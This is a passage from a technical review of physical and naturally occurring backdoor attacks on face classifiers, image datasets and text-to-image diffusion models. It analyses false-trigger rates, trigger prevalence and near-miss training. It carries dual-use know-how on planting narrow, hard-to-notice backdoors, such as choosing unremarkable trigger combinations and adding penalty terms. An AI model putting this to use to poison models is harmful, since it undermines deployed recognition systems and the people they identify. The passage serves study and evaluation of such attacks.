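Chen and colleagues reported numbers that fit the same pattern, although they didn't interpret them this way. In one attack they blended a Hello Kitty cartoon faintly into whole photographs of faces. With 1,154 poisoned examples, clean accuracy fell from 97.83% to 97.22% when the cartoon had 5% of the weight in the blended picture, and to 95.59% when it had 2%. A random pattern also reduced clean accuracy more when it was fainter. At 2% a poisoned picture is almost an ordinary face with the wrong name, so the model may have linked the target name to ordinary faces. They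 don't report which wrong names the model gave, so this is a guess.

### Wrong keys that never worked

The 0% score for wrong keys, which Chen and colleagues report for every attack, seems to contradict the bandana results.

For most of their glasses attacks, they pasted a picture of glasses from the internet onto photographs of faces, leaving the skin visible through the transparent parts. The triggers were a pair of black-framed reading glasses and a pair of purple sunglasses. They made wrong keys from pictures of other glasses, and their appendix shows one wrong pair of each kind. The backdoors they trained partly on photographs of five friends in real glasses also scored 0%.

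In both studies, other glasses rarely or never set off a glasses backdoor when the clean data included people in glasses. The clean data for the ten-person models certainly did. The data Chen and colleagues used almost certainly did too, because it came from YouTube videos of 1,283 people, although they don't count how many wore glasses. The high activation rates in the other study come from the bandana models and from the seven-person models trained without any images of eyeglasses.

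The balance between clean and poisoned pictures also differed greatly. Chen and colleagues drew 90 pictures of each person in every pass through the data, or 115,470 in all. If the target had the average of about 470 pictures and the attacker added 57 poisoned examples, about 10 of the 90 pictures drawn under the target's name would be poisoned. If one person in 50 wore glasses, each pass would also include about 2,300 correctly labelled pictures of people in glasses. A rule that gave the target's name to anyone in glasses would get the 10 poisoned pictures right and the 2,300 clean ones wrong. In the seven-person models, the same rule would get no clean training pictures wrong.

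| Study and trigger | Similar objects in the clean pictures | Share of training pictures poisoned | Result on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, bandana, ten people | None reported | About 1 in 4 | More than half of 26 accessories fired it over 50% of the time |
| Wenger and colleagues, sunglasses, ten people | Eyeglasses on three people | About 1 in 4 | 14 of 15 other pairs never fired it |
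| Wenger and colleagues, sunglasses, seven people | None | About 1 in 4 | All 15 other pairs always fired it |
| Chen and colleagues, pasted glasses, 1,283 people | Probably many glasses | About 1 in 12,000 | Wrong glasses never fired it |

The share of one in four assumes that the accessory tests used the same mixture as the main experiments in that study.

Retraining only part of a network can't by itself explain the difference. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, retraining only the last layer. Others had trained the first 37 layers on 2.6 million clean pictures. This resembles what Wenger and colleagues did, but wrong keys still scored 0%, so the training pictures are the more likely cause.

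How the poisoned pictures are made may matter too. Pasting the same image of glasses onto every face gives the model a nearly fixed pattern that varies mainly in size. Photographs of a real bandana vary with the fold, angle and light, and a model that learns to respond to all of them may also respond to other pieces of cloth. But in a small test, Chen and colleagues also found no wrong-key firings with the five friends, who wore real glasses and were photographed from five angles, some nearly side-on.

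A score of 0% is also less conclusive if the researchers tried only a few different wrong objects. Pasting each wrong pair of glasses onto thousands of faces would reveal little about a third or fourth pair. In the accessory study, one pair of sunglasses in 15 set off the backdoor. If that rate held for lookalikes in general, a test with only the two wrong pairs in the appendix would find no accidental activation 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues may have tried more pairs than they illustrate.

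Some of the paper's backdoors were too weak for the test to mean much, since a backdoor that rarely fires on its own trigger will rarely fire on lookalikes either. With 57 poisoned examples, in which large black-framed glasses appeared at 20% opacity, the backdoor fired on only 7.25% of pictures with the correct glasses. With 577 examples, every trigger in that experiment worked more than 90% of the time, and wrong keys still scored 0%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a backdoor can be both reliable and narrow.

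Although the backdoor in these models did not spread to different triggers, it did spread to stronger versions of its own trigger. The models had seen only faint glasses in the poisoned pictures, but fully opaque glasses also activated the backdoor. Similarly, in models trained with a Hello Kitty cartoon blended in at 2% weight, the backdoor activated far more often when the cartoon's weight was 20% than when it was 10%. These models always identified the cartoon alone, with no face, as the target.

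Neither study tested a bandana backdoor in a model trained on many people, some of them in headbands and hats, which would settle the question. Wenger and colleagues trained models on up to 500 people, and the bandana and sunglasses triggers still worked more than 95% of the time, but the paper reports no accessory tests on those models. If the explanation from clean data is right, headbands should activate the backdoor in the larger models less often.

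### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Most attacks with real objects depend on false labels (Dao, Doan and Wong, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*), which someone looking through the training pictures can see, such as Ben's name on a photograph of Ana. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried to plant a backdoor with poisoned pictures that have correct labels and don't show the trigger. They found that unintended objects and people could set it off.

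Their attacker wants one person, the source, to pass for the target by wearing sunglasses. If Ana is the source and Ben the target, the attacker takes a few of Ben's own photographs and changes each pixel slightly, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. He chooses the changes so that training on these photographs alters the model much as training on pictures of Ana in sunglasses, falsely labelled "Ben", would. To find them, he minimises

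$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_s}\bigl[\ell\bigl(F(\tilde{x}_s;\theta(\delta)),\,y_t\bigr)\bigr],$$

where δ stands for the pixel changes, $\theta(\delta)$ for the parameters of a model trained on the changed photographs, $\tilde{x}_s$ for a picture of Ana in the sunglasses and $y_t$ for Ben's name. With the best of their three methods for approximating this, changing 5% of the target's photographs was enough for success rates between 85% and 99.4% across five randomly chosen pairs of people.

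The average covers only pictures of Ana in the sunglasses, not Carl in the same sunglasses or Ana in a hat, so nothing discourages the model from labelling those pictures as Ben too. The bandana attack has the same gap, although its poisoned pictures look completely different. Dao and colleagues call accidental activation a key limitation of their attack and add terms to the objective to make the model respond less to other people wearing the trigger.

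More activations count as accidents here than in the bandana attack, because the backdoor is meant to work only for intended wearers. If Carl borrows Ana's sunglasses and sets off the backdoor, that is an accident even though the real trigger is in view. Dao and colleagues chose this narrower goal partly because innocent wearers might notice and report the error. They took 21,238 face pictures of ten volunteers, including 8,104 extra ones to study accidental activation.

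The training data can also cause the error without an attack. In one of the five pairs, a model trained without added sunglasses pictures misidentified the source in sunglasses as the target 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues think this happened because the target's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses in shape and texture. When they removed the training pictures with the strongest resemblance, the success rate dropped sharply.

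In the accessory study, eyeglasses on people other than the target helped keep the sunglasses backdoor narrow. Here, eyeglasses on the target made the model more likely to link eyewear with his name. The effect of similar objects in the clean data therefore depends on whose pictures contain them.

Dao and colleagues also tried adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses. In the other four pairs, this never caused the model to misname the source, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target's data. The model could recognise the target's face in them, so it did not need to use the sunglasses. With false labels, the poisoned photographs show several people under one name, so the model cannot rely on a single face.

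In the pair with the eyeglasses, however, the same harmless-looking pictures raised the success rate from 26% to 35% at a 5% share and to 81.5% at a 10% share. Such photographs could come from a target who likes sunglasses and has no connection to any attacker. A researcher who measured only the final model would attribute all of the errors to a backdoor, but a comparison model trained without the added pictures shows that about a third of those at the 10% share would have happened anyway.

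## How often trigger objects already appear in ordinary image collections

Tests with real objects measure how readily a backdoor fires on its trigger or on something similar. They don't measure how often strangers bring such objects into view, because the researchers chose what each volunteer wore. Calculating the false-trigger rate also requires this prevalence. The nearest published evidence comes from researchers who counted everyday objects in large public image collections because they wanted to use them as triggers.

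### Searching a collection for ready-made triggers

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wanted to spare other researchers the work of photographing volunteers. Their later conference version, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, mentions that the face collection used in the bandana experiments took months to assemble, although it covered only ten people. Large collections already contain many pictures in which two objects appear together, so someone can create a backdoor without taking or editing a photograph. For example, if they relabel every picture of a table with a pencil on it from "table" to "chair", a model trained on the result will have a backdoor with the pencil as its trigger.

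The search requires a list of the objects visible in each picture. Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million training pictures, includes lists that people have checked. They cover 483 kinds of object and average 9.8 objects per picture. ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, has no such lists, so the researchers used labels that another group had produced with a recognition model.

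They then turn the lists into a graph in which each kind of object is a node. An edge joins two objects that appear together in at least 15 pictures, and its weight is the number of those pictures. In Open Images, for example, the edges that join jeans to guitars, motorcycles, high heels, scarves and skateboards have weights between 81 and 268.

A good trigger, they reason, appears alongside many kinds of object and appears often with each. They look for such objects with centrality scores, which measure how well connected a node is. The simplest is degree, the number of edges at a node or the sum of their weights. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

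$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i\neq k}\frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes between nodes *j* and *k*, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through node *i*. If horses and guitars seldom share a picture but both often appear with jeans, the shortest route between them runs through jeans, which raises the score for jeans. They also tried closeness, which favours nodes a short distance from all the others, and eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links to well-connected nodes. They found roughly the same objects with all four scores.

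A high score makes jeans a candidate trigger. An attacker could poison any class joined to jeans, but some of those classes also appear with each other. If skateboards were in many of the pictures of scarves, the model might link the target class to skateboards instead of jeans. The researchers therefore look for the largest set of classes that all have an edge to jeans but none to each other. Finding this set exactly is impractical on a big graph, so they run a fast approximate search several times. For jeans in Open Images, the search found guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses.

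Pictures that show one of these things with jeans then get the target label, and pictures that show one without jeans keep their original label.

### Which triggers the search found and how well they worked

Wenger and colleagues kept a trigger only if it could poison at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. They also discarded triggers that were people or parts of people, such as "man" or "human hand", because these are so common that one might appear in a picture by accident and activate the backdoor.

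The researchers' lists of remaining triggers contain 25 different names for ImageNet, including doormats, buckets, wigs, plastic bags and blue jeans. The Open Images lists contain nine: wheels, tyres, chairs, houseplants, jeans, dresses, suits, glasses and sunglasses. The ImageNet lists may be incomplete, since they leave out chain-link fences, which the researchers also used as a trigger when training models.

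For each collection, the researchers took the three triggers with the highest betweenness and trained models on sets of about ten classes, poisoning a fifth of the training pictures.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images, no backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images, overlapping classes allowed | 58% | 63% |
| Open Images, classes that rarely overlap | 72% | 68% |
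| ImageNet, no backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet, overlapping classes allowed | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet, classes that rarely overlap | 70% | 58% |

Choosing classes that rarely overlap improved both clean accuracy and attack success rate on Open Images. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 11 points but lowered the attack success rate by 13. Some of that drop may be noise, because the ImageNet success rates varied by 8 to 10 points.

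These backdoors are much weaker than the bandana's, which fired on 98% of pictures in one network. The graph treats all jeans as one object, and the researchers acknowledge assuming that different examples of an object look fairly alike. Jeans vary in colour and cut, and a photograph of a guitarist may show only one knee of a pair. The task was also harder, since even the models without a backdoor misclassified about one clean picture in five.

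Adding clean data weakened the backdoor further. In Open Images, the jeans trigger worked on 68% of pictures when the training set included five extra clean classes and 63% when it included ten.

The backdoors also reduced clean accuracy, by 7 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. If all of that loss came from pictures misclassified as the target class, the backdoors would activate on roughly 8% to 12% of trigger-free pictures from other classes. The researchers don't report which wrong labels the models gave, so the actual rate could be much lower.

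### An object that is easy to use is also common

Under the paper's selection rules, an object qualifies as a trigger only if it already appears often and with many other things. Such an object will also appear often in front of cameras when no attacker is present. This is an inference from the rules, because the paper doesn't measure accidental activation.

The search accepts a trigger only if it appears in at least 50 pictures in each of at least five classes. That is at least about 250 pictures, or one in 6,800 of the Open Images training set. In the camera example, the attacker needed a trigger that strangers carry about ten times a day, or in one picture in 10,000, for half of the activations to be his own. If objects passed that camera as often as they appear in Open Images, even the rarest trigger the search could accept would appear with strangers about 15 times a day.

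Jeans are well above the floor. The five edge weights mentioned earlier add up to 709, or about one picture in 2,400, and they count only jeans that appear next to one of five objects. A camera at an office entrance would capture jeans far more often. Suppose one picture in ten shows jeans and the backdoor fires on 75% of those, the success rate of the best jeans model on Open Images. Strangers would then set it off 7,500 times a day, and the attacker, wearing jeans, would set it off seven or eight times.

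Five of the nine Open Images triggers are things people wear. The researchers excluded "man" and "woman" because they are too common, yet jeans and glasses appear in many of the same pictures. They acknowledge that a trigger's viability depends on the situation and is a matter of judgement. A doormat might be a good trigger for a model that sorts pictures of dogs in a park, but not for a doorbell camera, which would often have one in view.

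An attacker who takes his own photographs, as in the bandana experiments, or pastes in a picture of unusual glasses can avoid the problem by choosing a rare object. The problem is worst for an attacker who can change labels but not pictures, such as a dishonest worker at a labelling company, because he can use only objects that already appear many times in the collection.

The method also allows such an attacker to poison a single class, which would take only 50 pictures, or one in 34,000 of those in Open Images. But in a class that only just met both minimums, with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it, one picture in five would contain the trigger. This is the prevalence that matters if users mostly submit pictures of that class.

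### Green cars, racing stripes and striped walls

For colours and textures, the available counts come from the federated-learning experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They chose their three triggers because CIFAR-10 already contained pictures suitable for training the backdoor, and jeans are attractive as a trigger for the same reason. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the counts refer to the 50,000 training pictures, a tenth of which are cars.

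| Trigger | Pictures in CIFAR-10 | Share of all pictures | Share of car pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cars | 30 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Cars with racing stripes | 21 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Cars in front of a vertically striped wall | 12 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

If the hypothetical camera system saw the same mixture of pictures, it would photograph about 60 green cars and 24 cars in front of striped walls a day. For a system that photographs only cars, such as one at a car park, the figures would be about 600 and 240.

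These counts cover only cars. Nobody counted possible lookalikes such as a green truck or a horse in front of a striped wall, and in the camera example lookalikes caused most of the accidental activations.

The researchers trained each backdoor on all but three of the available pictures, which meant nine for the striped wall. They measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of the other three. A success rate close to 100% therefore shows that the backdoor works on three photographs in many positions, but it is weak evidence about the green cars a deployed model might see.

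The green-car backdoor also faded faster than the striped-wall one as other participants went on training the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the pictures that honest participants hold, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. If they are right, an attacker in federated learning who chooses a more common feature gets a backdoor that activates by accident more often and disappears sooner.

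The clean pictures in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* never contained the trigger, but those in ordinary training data may. If an attacker could relabel only some of the pictures that contain jeans, the rest would stay in the training data with their correct labels, and the model may learn from them to ignore jeans. The more common the trigger, the more correctly labelled pictures of it there are likely to be.

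### Test sets from which the trigger has been removed

Bagdasaryan and colleagues rearranged CIFAR-10 so that only the attacker had training pictures with the trigger. They say the attack doesn't depend on this, but the model forgets the backdoor faster if honest participants have similar pictures. They did not report false positives, which they call "not well-defined" for this kind of backdoor because the model also answers "bird", correctly, for real birds. Excluding the real birds, as Chen and colleagues excluded the target's own pictures, would avoid this problem.

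In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) tested a defence that looks for suspicious model updates from participants. One of the nine attacks they tried used a striped wall as its trigger. They removed pictures containing the wall from the participants' training data and from the test set "so that the trigger is unique". This suits their purpose, because stray triggers would blur the difference between honest and poisoned updates. But it also leaves no stray triggers in the test set, so the accuracy they report can't include any coincidental activation.

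The models' accuracy did not reveal the attack. Without a defence, averaging all 20 participants' updates, nine of which were poisoned, produced a model with 64.7% accuracy on this test set. Averaging only the 11 honest updates gave 63.6%.

Leaving the trigger pictures in would hardly have changed this. If green cars are as common in CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures as in its training pictures, the test set contains about six. A backdoor that made the model label all six "bird" would lower accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. To show the effect, researchers would have to find those six pictures and report the model's predictions for them separately.

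*Natural Backdoor Datasets* also measures clean accuracy only on pictures without the trigger. The jeans model could therefore score 77% on clean pictures while assigning three-quarters of pictures with jeans to the target class. A user whose pictures often show people in jeans would see much lower accuracy.

### Trigger-like patterns in models that nobody attacked

Some patterns push pictures towards one class even in models trained on clean data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for these patterns in 56 downloaded models, of which 40 classify images, 14 process text and two analyse computer code.

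The simplest kind is a small patch. The search looks for a mask *m*, which determines where the patch goes, and a pattern δ, which determines what it looks like. The picture *x* then becomes

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the patch replaces it. An optimiser adjusts *m* and δ until the model gives a chosen class for most pictures with the patch, with a penalty that grows steeply as the patch approaches a size limit. For ImageNet models, 300 pictures were enough to build most kinds of pattern.

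A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one standard VGG16 model to assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches worked on 88% of pictures on average. Tao and colleagues also searched for style changes that affect the whole picture. Changes resembling a photo filter worked on 68% of pictures on average, and changes resembling sunrise light worked on 90%. All 56 models had at least one such weakness, and together they had 315.

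The training data seem to be the main cause. The researchers built patterns to work on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns still worked on more than 70% of pictures. The researchers suspect that all the models had learned the same superficial features from the same pictures.

These percentages describe pictures to which somebody added a pattern designed to change the model's answer, so they are not false-trigger rates. An ordinary scene is very unlikely to contain the exact patch. Whole-picture changes are closer to everyday conditions, since real photographs vary in colour and tone, but the search optimised those changes too. Nobody has measured how often an unedited photograph comes close enough to one of these patterns to change the model's answer.

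Even so, the result is one more reason to test a backdoored model alongside one trained on the same data without the poisoned labels. The co-occurrence counts suggest how an everyday object could have a similar effect. If most skateboards in a training set appear with jeans, a model might be more likely to predict "skateboard" for images containing jeans, even if no images were relabelled. This seems to be why antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

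### From a collection to a camera

Dataset counts are a poor guide to how often trigger objects appear in live use, partly because the labels are unreliable. Wenger and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for turning the recognition model's output into ImageNet labels by checking 20 pictures by hand. Even the best threshold gave 14 wrong labels and missed 16 objects. The collection averages 2.9 objects per picture, so about a quarter of the labels were wrong and about a quarter of the objects were missed.

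The categories don't match an attacker's trigger either. "Jeans" covers every pair, so the count is too high for an attacker who trained on one distinctive pair. The count is too low for a model that also responds to dark trousers, because the graph records which objects appear together but not which look alike. The graph therefore can't show how common lookalikes are unless someone first decides which classes count as lookalikes. Those classes are hard to guess, since a hat passed for a bandana in tests with real objects.

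People took the pictures in these collections because something in the scene was worth photographing, whereas a fixed camera records whatever passes. Collections assembled years ago also don't show what people wear now. Driving recordings that happen to show traffic cones are closer to live use because they come from cameras mounted on cars.

A sample of the system's own pictures would be the most direct evidence, but a trigger rare enough to suit the attacker is hard to count. If it appears in one picture in 10,000, an operator would need about 100,000 pictures to expect ten sightings, which is a full day's output in the camera example. The operator would also have to know which object to look for.

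## Training a backdoor to ignore near-misses, and what that costs

Attackers usually reduce accidental activations by adding near-miss examples, which are correctly labelled training pictures of things that resemble the trigger. These examples should make the backdoor less likely to activate when the trigger is absent. They may also prevent it from activating on some photographs of the real trigger, because those photographs vary too and the model has learned to reject anything slightly different.

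The experiments on faces, hair colour and handwritten digits described below used image classifiers. The most detailed figures on the drawbacks of training a backdoor to ignore near-misses come from text-to-image models and vision-language models.

### A threshold model of the trade

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real network. Suppose a network gives each picture a score, and the backdoor fires when the score is above a threshold *c*. Pictures of the trigger get different scores because the light, angle and distance vary. Assume that these scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation σ, and that pictures of a lookalike follow a curve of equal spread with a lower mean, $\mu_l$. The attack success rate *s* and the rate *r* at which the lookalike sets off the backdoor are then

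$$s=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t-c}{\sigma}\right),\qquad r=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_l-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Combining the two equations removes the threshold:

$$r=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(s)-d\bigr),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_l}{\sigma}.$$

The only other quantity that matters is *d*, the gap between the two means in standard deviations. For an attack success rate of 95%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below the trigger's mean. If *d* is 2, the threshold is only 0.355 standard deviations above the lookalike's mean, and about 36% of lookalike pictures score above it. If *d* is 3, about 9% do.

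| Gap between trigger and lookalike | False triggers at 80% attack success | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% |

False triggers rise sharply as attack success approaches 100%. With a gap of three, raising attack success from 95% to 99% nearly triples them.

In the earlier camera example, 2,000 lookalikes and 100 real triggers passed the camera each day. At 95% attack success, lookalikes would cause about 720 accidental activations a day with a gap of two, and about 175 with a gap of three. The gap would have to reach about 3.3 before lookalikes caused no more accidental activations than strangers carrying the real trigger.

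An attacker can therefore reduce false triggers by raising the threshold, which makes the attack succeed less often, or by widening the gap between the trigger and its lookalikes, which need not. Near-miss examples are meant to widen the gap, but they can do so only if some visible feature separates the trigger from the lookalike and training makes the network use that feature.

### Photographs of other bandanas

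Wenger and colleagues tried this on their face classifiers and called it "false positive training". They photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas of randomly chosen styles and colours, labelled each picture with the wearer's own name and added the pictures to the clean training data. They then retrained all the bandana models and tested them on the same 26 accessories.

The false positive rates fell sharply, though not to zero. Wenger and colleagues plot a rate for each accessory but don't give an average, so the reduction is hard to state in one number. The eyeglasses that three volunteers happened to wear had narrowed the sunglasses backdoor in much the same way.

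The added photographs showed bandanas, but the test accessories included headbands, hats and masks, so the effect must have spread to objects that were not in those photographs. The earlier weighted-sum calculation for headbands suggests why. In that calculation, the bandana had to add 10 to the score for the target, and anything that added more than 5 set off the backdoor.

Suppose the attacker's bandana raises two of the network's useful features: one that detects cloth around the head, by 3, and one that detects the bandana's particular print, by 1. Without near-miss examples, the smallest weights that produce a total of 10 are 3 for cloth and 1 for print, so the cloth contributes 9 and the print 1. A different bandana then adds 9 and a headband that raises the cloth feature by 2 adds 6, and either is enough to set off the backdoor.

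Correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas push the weight on cloth towards zero, so the weight on print has to rise to 10 to keep the total at 10. The headband now adds nothing, although the training data never included a headband. A shirt with the same print now adds 10, up from 1. Near-miss examples teach the model to ignore only the features they share with the trigger, and they can make it more sensitive to a trigger feature that nobody thought to include in them.

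The added photographs also narrow the trigger from any bandana to the attacker's own, so there should be far fewer coincidental activations.

Wenger and colleagues report the false positive rates of the retrained models but not how often those models still responded to the real bandana, so it is unknown how much the retraining weakened the backdoor. Another of their experiments suggests that larger triggers withstand extra clean data better. When they added photographs of 65 public figures to those of their ten volunteers, the bandana still worked on 98% of pictures and the sunglasses on 100%. White tape, which had worked on 98% in the ten-person VGG16 models, fell to 68%, and dot stickers fell from 100% to 85%. This is only a rough guide, since the poisoned pictures also made up a smaller share of the total and the public figures weren't chosen as near-misses.

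Near-misses can also be so common that the backdoor doesn't form. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, one of them keyed to square patches. On handwritten digits, white squares in the corners worked, but black ones rarely did. The researchers explain that the pictures already contain many black pixels, so the model can't recognise the black square as a feature. Every clean digit with a dark corner was in effect a near-miss example. They measured attack success and the loss of clean accuracy, but not how often anything else set off the backdoors.

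### Pairs of pictures with and without the trigger

A related approach trains the model on two versions of the same picture, one with the trigger and the attacker's label and one without the trigger and with the correct label. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) did this in federated learning with image classifiers that predict a person's hair colour. They used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces and labelled the edited versions "black hair". An extra term in the training objective pushed the network's internal representations of the two versions apart.

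Since the sunglasses are the only systematic difference within a pair, the model can't lower its loss by linking the target class to the person's face or the background. That should reduce trigger-free activation, which was the problem with the earrings. It helps less with lookalikes, because the pairs contrast sunglasses with no sunglasses, and a rule that responds to any eyewear also fits them. Whether the model learns to ignore ordinary glasses depends on the other photographs in the training data, as it did for Wenger's volunteers.

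The method made the backdoor more reliable when the server tried to filter out suspicious updates. With one such filter, MultiKrum, and a ResNet-18 network, the attack success rate was 84.5%, compared with 52.1% for a simpler attack that also mixed clean and triggered pictures. However, clean accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 89.9% for the simpler attack and 87.5% for a model trained only by honest participants. Some of this loss could be accidental activation, but clean accuracy doesn't measure how many of the additional mistakes were people wrongly labelled "black hair". With most other filters, clean accuracy was within about three points of the honest model's. The next section covers attacks on driving and household-robot models, which also train on pairs.

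### Unusual yet unremarkable

Wenger and colleagues conclude from their accessory tests that a trigger must be "unique" enough to avoid false positives but "common" enough not to attract attention. These requirements conflict, because an object nobody notices is usually one many people own, while a guard might remember a very rare one.

The two requirements apply to different observers, though, so an attacker may be able to meet both. The model has to be able to distinguish the object from everything else in its input images, while people nearby must find nothing odd about it. A common item with an uncommon print might work, if the camera can resolve the print. So might a combination of ordinary items, such as a hat and a bow tie, which few people wear together.

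Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained face classifiers with backdoors of this kind, although their main aim was detection. They used the same YouTube collection of 1,283 people as the early glasses experiments, and pasted accessories such as hats, bow ties, sunglasses, masks and false moustaches onto the faces. Fifty of the networks had a single accessory as the trigger and ten had a pair. The training data for those ten also included faces wearing only one of the two accessories, labelled with the correct name.

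The ten networks returned the attacker's chosen name for 99.95% of faces with both accessories and for 1.2% of faces with only one. Their accuracy on clean pictures averaged 97.83%, compared with 97.86% for a network without a backdoor. In this experiment, training on near-miss examples made the backdoor specific to the pair of accessories, with almost no measured loss of accuracy.

A rate of 1.2% can still produce many accidents if one of the objects is common. In the earlier example of a trigger made of a bandana and sunglasses, about 5,000 innocent pictures a day showed sunglasses alone. At 1.2%, these would set off the backdoor about 60 times a day, and the few other cases would bring the total to about 66. A bandana alone as the trigger produced 98 accidents a day, so requiring both objects would reduce the number by only about a third. If sunglasses were as rare as bandanas, the total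 would be two or three a day.

Pasting in pictures of accessories also made the experiment easier, because the pictures vary much less than a real hat does when its wearer turns around. Photographs of real accessories would probably give a wider spread of scores, which in the threshold model means fewer successes, more false triggers or both.

The training pictures taught the networks to ignore a hat without a bow tie, but apparently not a hat of a different colour. To find hidden triggers, Raj and colleagues searched a separate collection of accessories, similar to the attacker's but not identical, for those that made a network return the target name. For the two-accessory networks, the objects they found produced the target name for 88.55% of faces on average, but the right kinds and colours of object were among the top five results only 20% of the time. In one network, accessories of slightly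 different colours worked on 99.68% of faces.

These percentages don't measure how often strangers would trigger the backdoor by accident, because the search looked for accessories that worked and, while scoring one accessory, replaced the other with a computed pattern. Some of the unexpected triggers may not come from the attack. When Raj and colleagues ran their detector on ten networks trained without poisoned pictures, it flagged about half of them because some accessory sent more than 80% of faces to a single name. The detector could flag a clean network for any of 1,283 names, so this effect can't explain all the unexpected triggers that sent faces to the attacker's target.

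### A penalty on incomplete triggers

The clearest measured trade-off between specificity and attack success comes from models that draw a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these models in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their attack, SemBD, has the same problem with near-misses, but its triggers are prompts rather than pictures, so its percentages can't be applied directly to cameras or classifiers.

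The trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. It combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Any wording of that idea should make the model draw what the attacker chose. A prompt about a cat in a garden should not. Chen, Jiang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for responding to incomplete versions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}}.$$

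The first term is small when the altered model treats the full trigger as if it were the attacker's own prompt. The second, weighted by λ, is small when the altered model treats fragments of the trigger as the original model did. The results below are for a range of λ values on two versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. The false-trigger rate is the share of incomplete prompts that set off the backdoor.

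| Penalty strength (1 = strongest tried) | False triggers, version 1.5 | False triggers, SDXL | Attack success, version 1.5 | Attack success, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.78% | 80.85% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 27.93% | 29.79% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 12.16% | 13.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.04% | 5.72% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.29% | 1.82% | 100% | 93.55% |
| 0.9 | 1.22% | 10.33% | 98.00% | 72.56% |
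| 1 | 0.30% | 10.03% | 95.86% | 84.74% |

Without a penalty, more than three-quarters of the incomplete prompts set off the backdoor. The weakest penalty removed nearly two-thirds of these false triggers with no measured loss of attack success, and a medium one cut the false-trigger rate from 77.78% to 3.04% on version 1.5. In terms of the threshold model, the penalty widened the gap.

Stronger penalties lowered attack success, and on SDXL they also made the backdoor less specific. At a strength of 0.9, the backdoor fired on fewer complete triggers and more incomplete ones than at 0.6. Under the threshold model, the gap between complete and incomplete triggers shrinks from about 3.6 standard deviations to about 1.9. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced both successes and false triggers, so the strong penalty seems to have made the backdoor worse at distinguishing complete triggers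 from incomplete ones. The figures are uneven, however. On version 1.5, false triggers rose from 3.04% to 7.29% between strengths 0.5 and 0.6, so differences of a few points may be chance.

The low rates probably understate how often incomplete prompts set off the backdoor, because the test prompts were built from the same fragments that the penalty had trained the model to ignore. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tested 100 newly written prompts of each type, and these set off the backdoor more often.

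| Prompt | False triggers, version 1.5 | False triggers, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar in meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four types with one element missing average about 11% on version 1.5 and 20% on SDXL, several times the headline rates. The backdoors mostly ignored prompts far from the trigger but activated more often on those that were almost complete. Anyone who tests a backdoor only on the near-misses used in training would overestimate its specificity in the same way. The test of the five-bandana models was better in this respect, because the 26 accessories weren't the objects in the added photographs.

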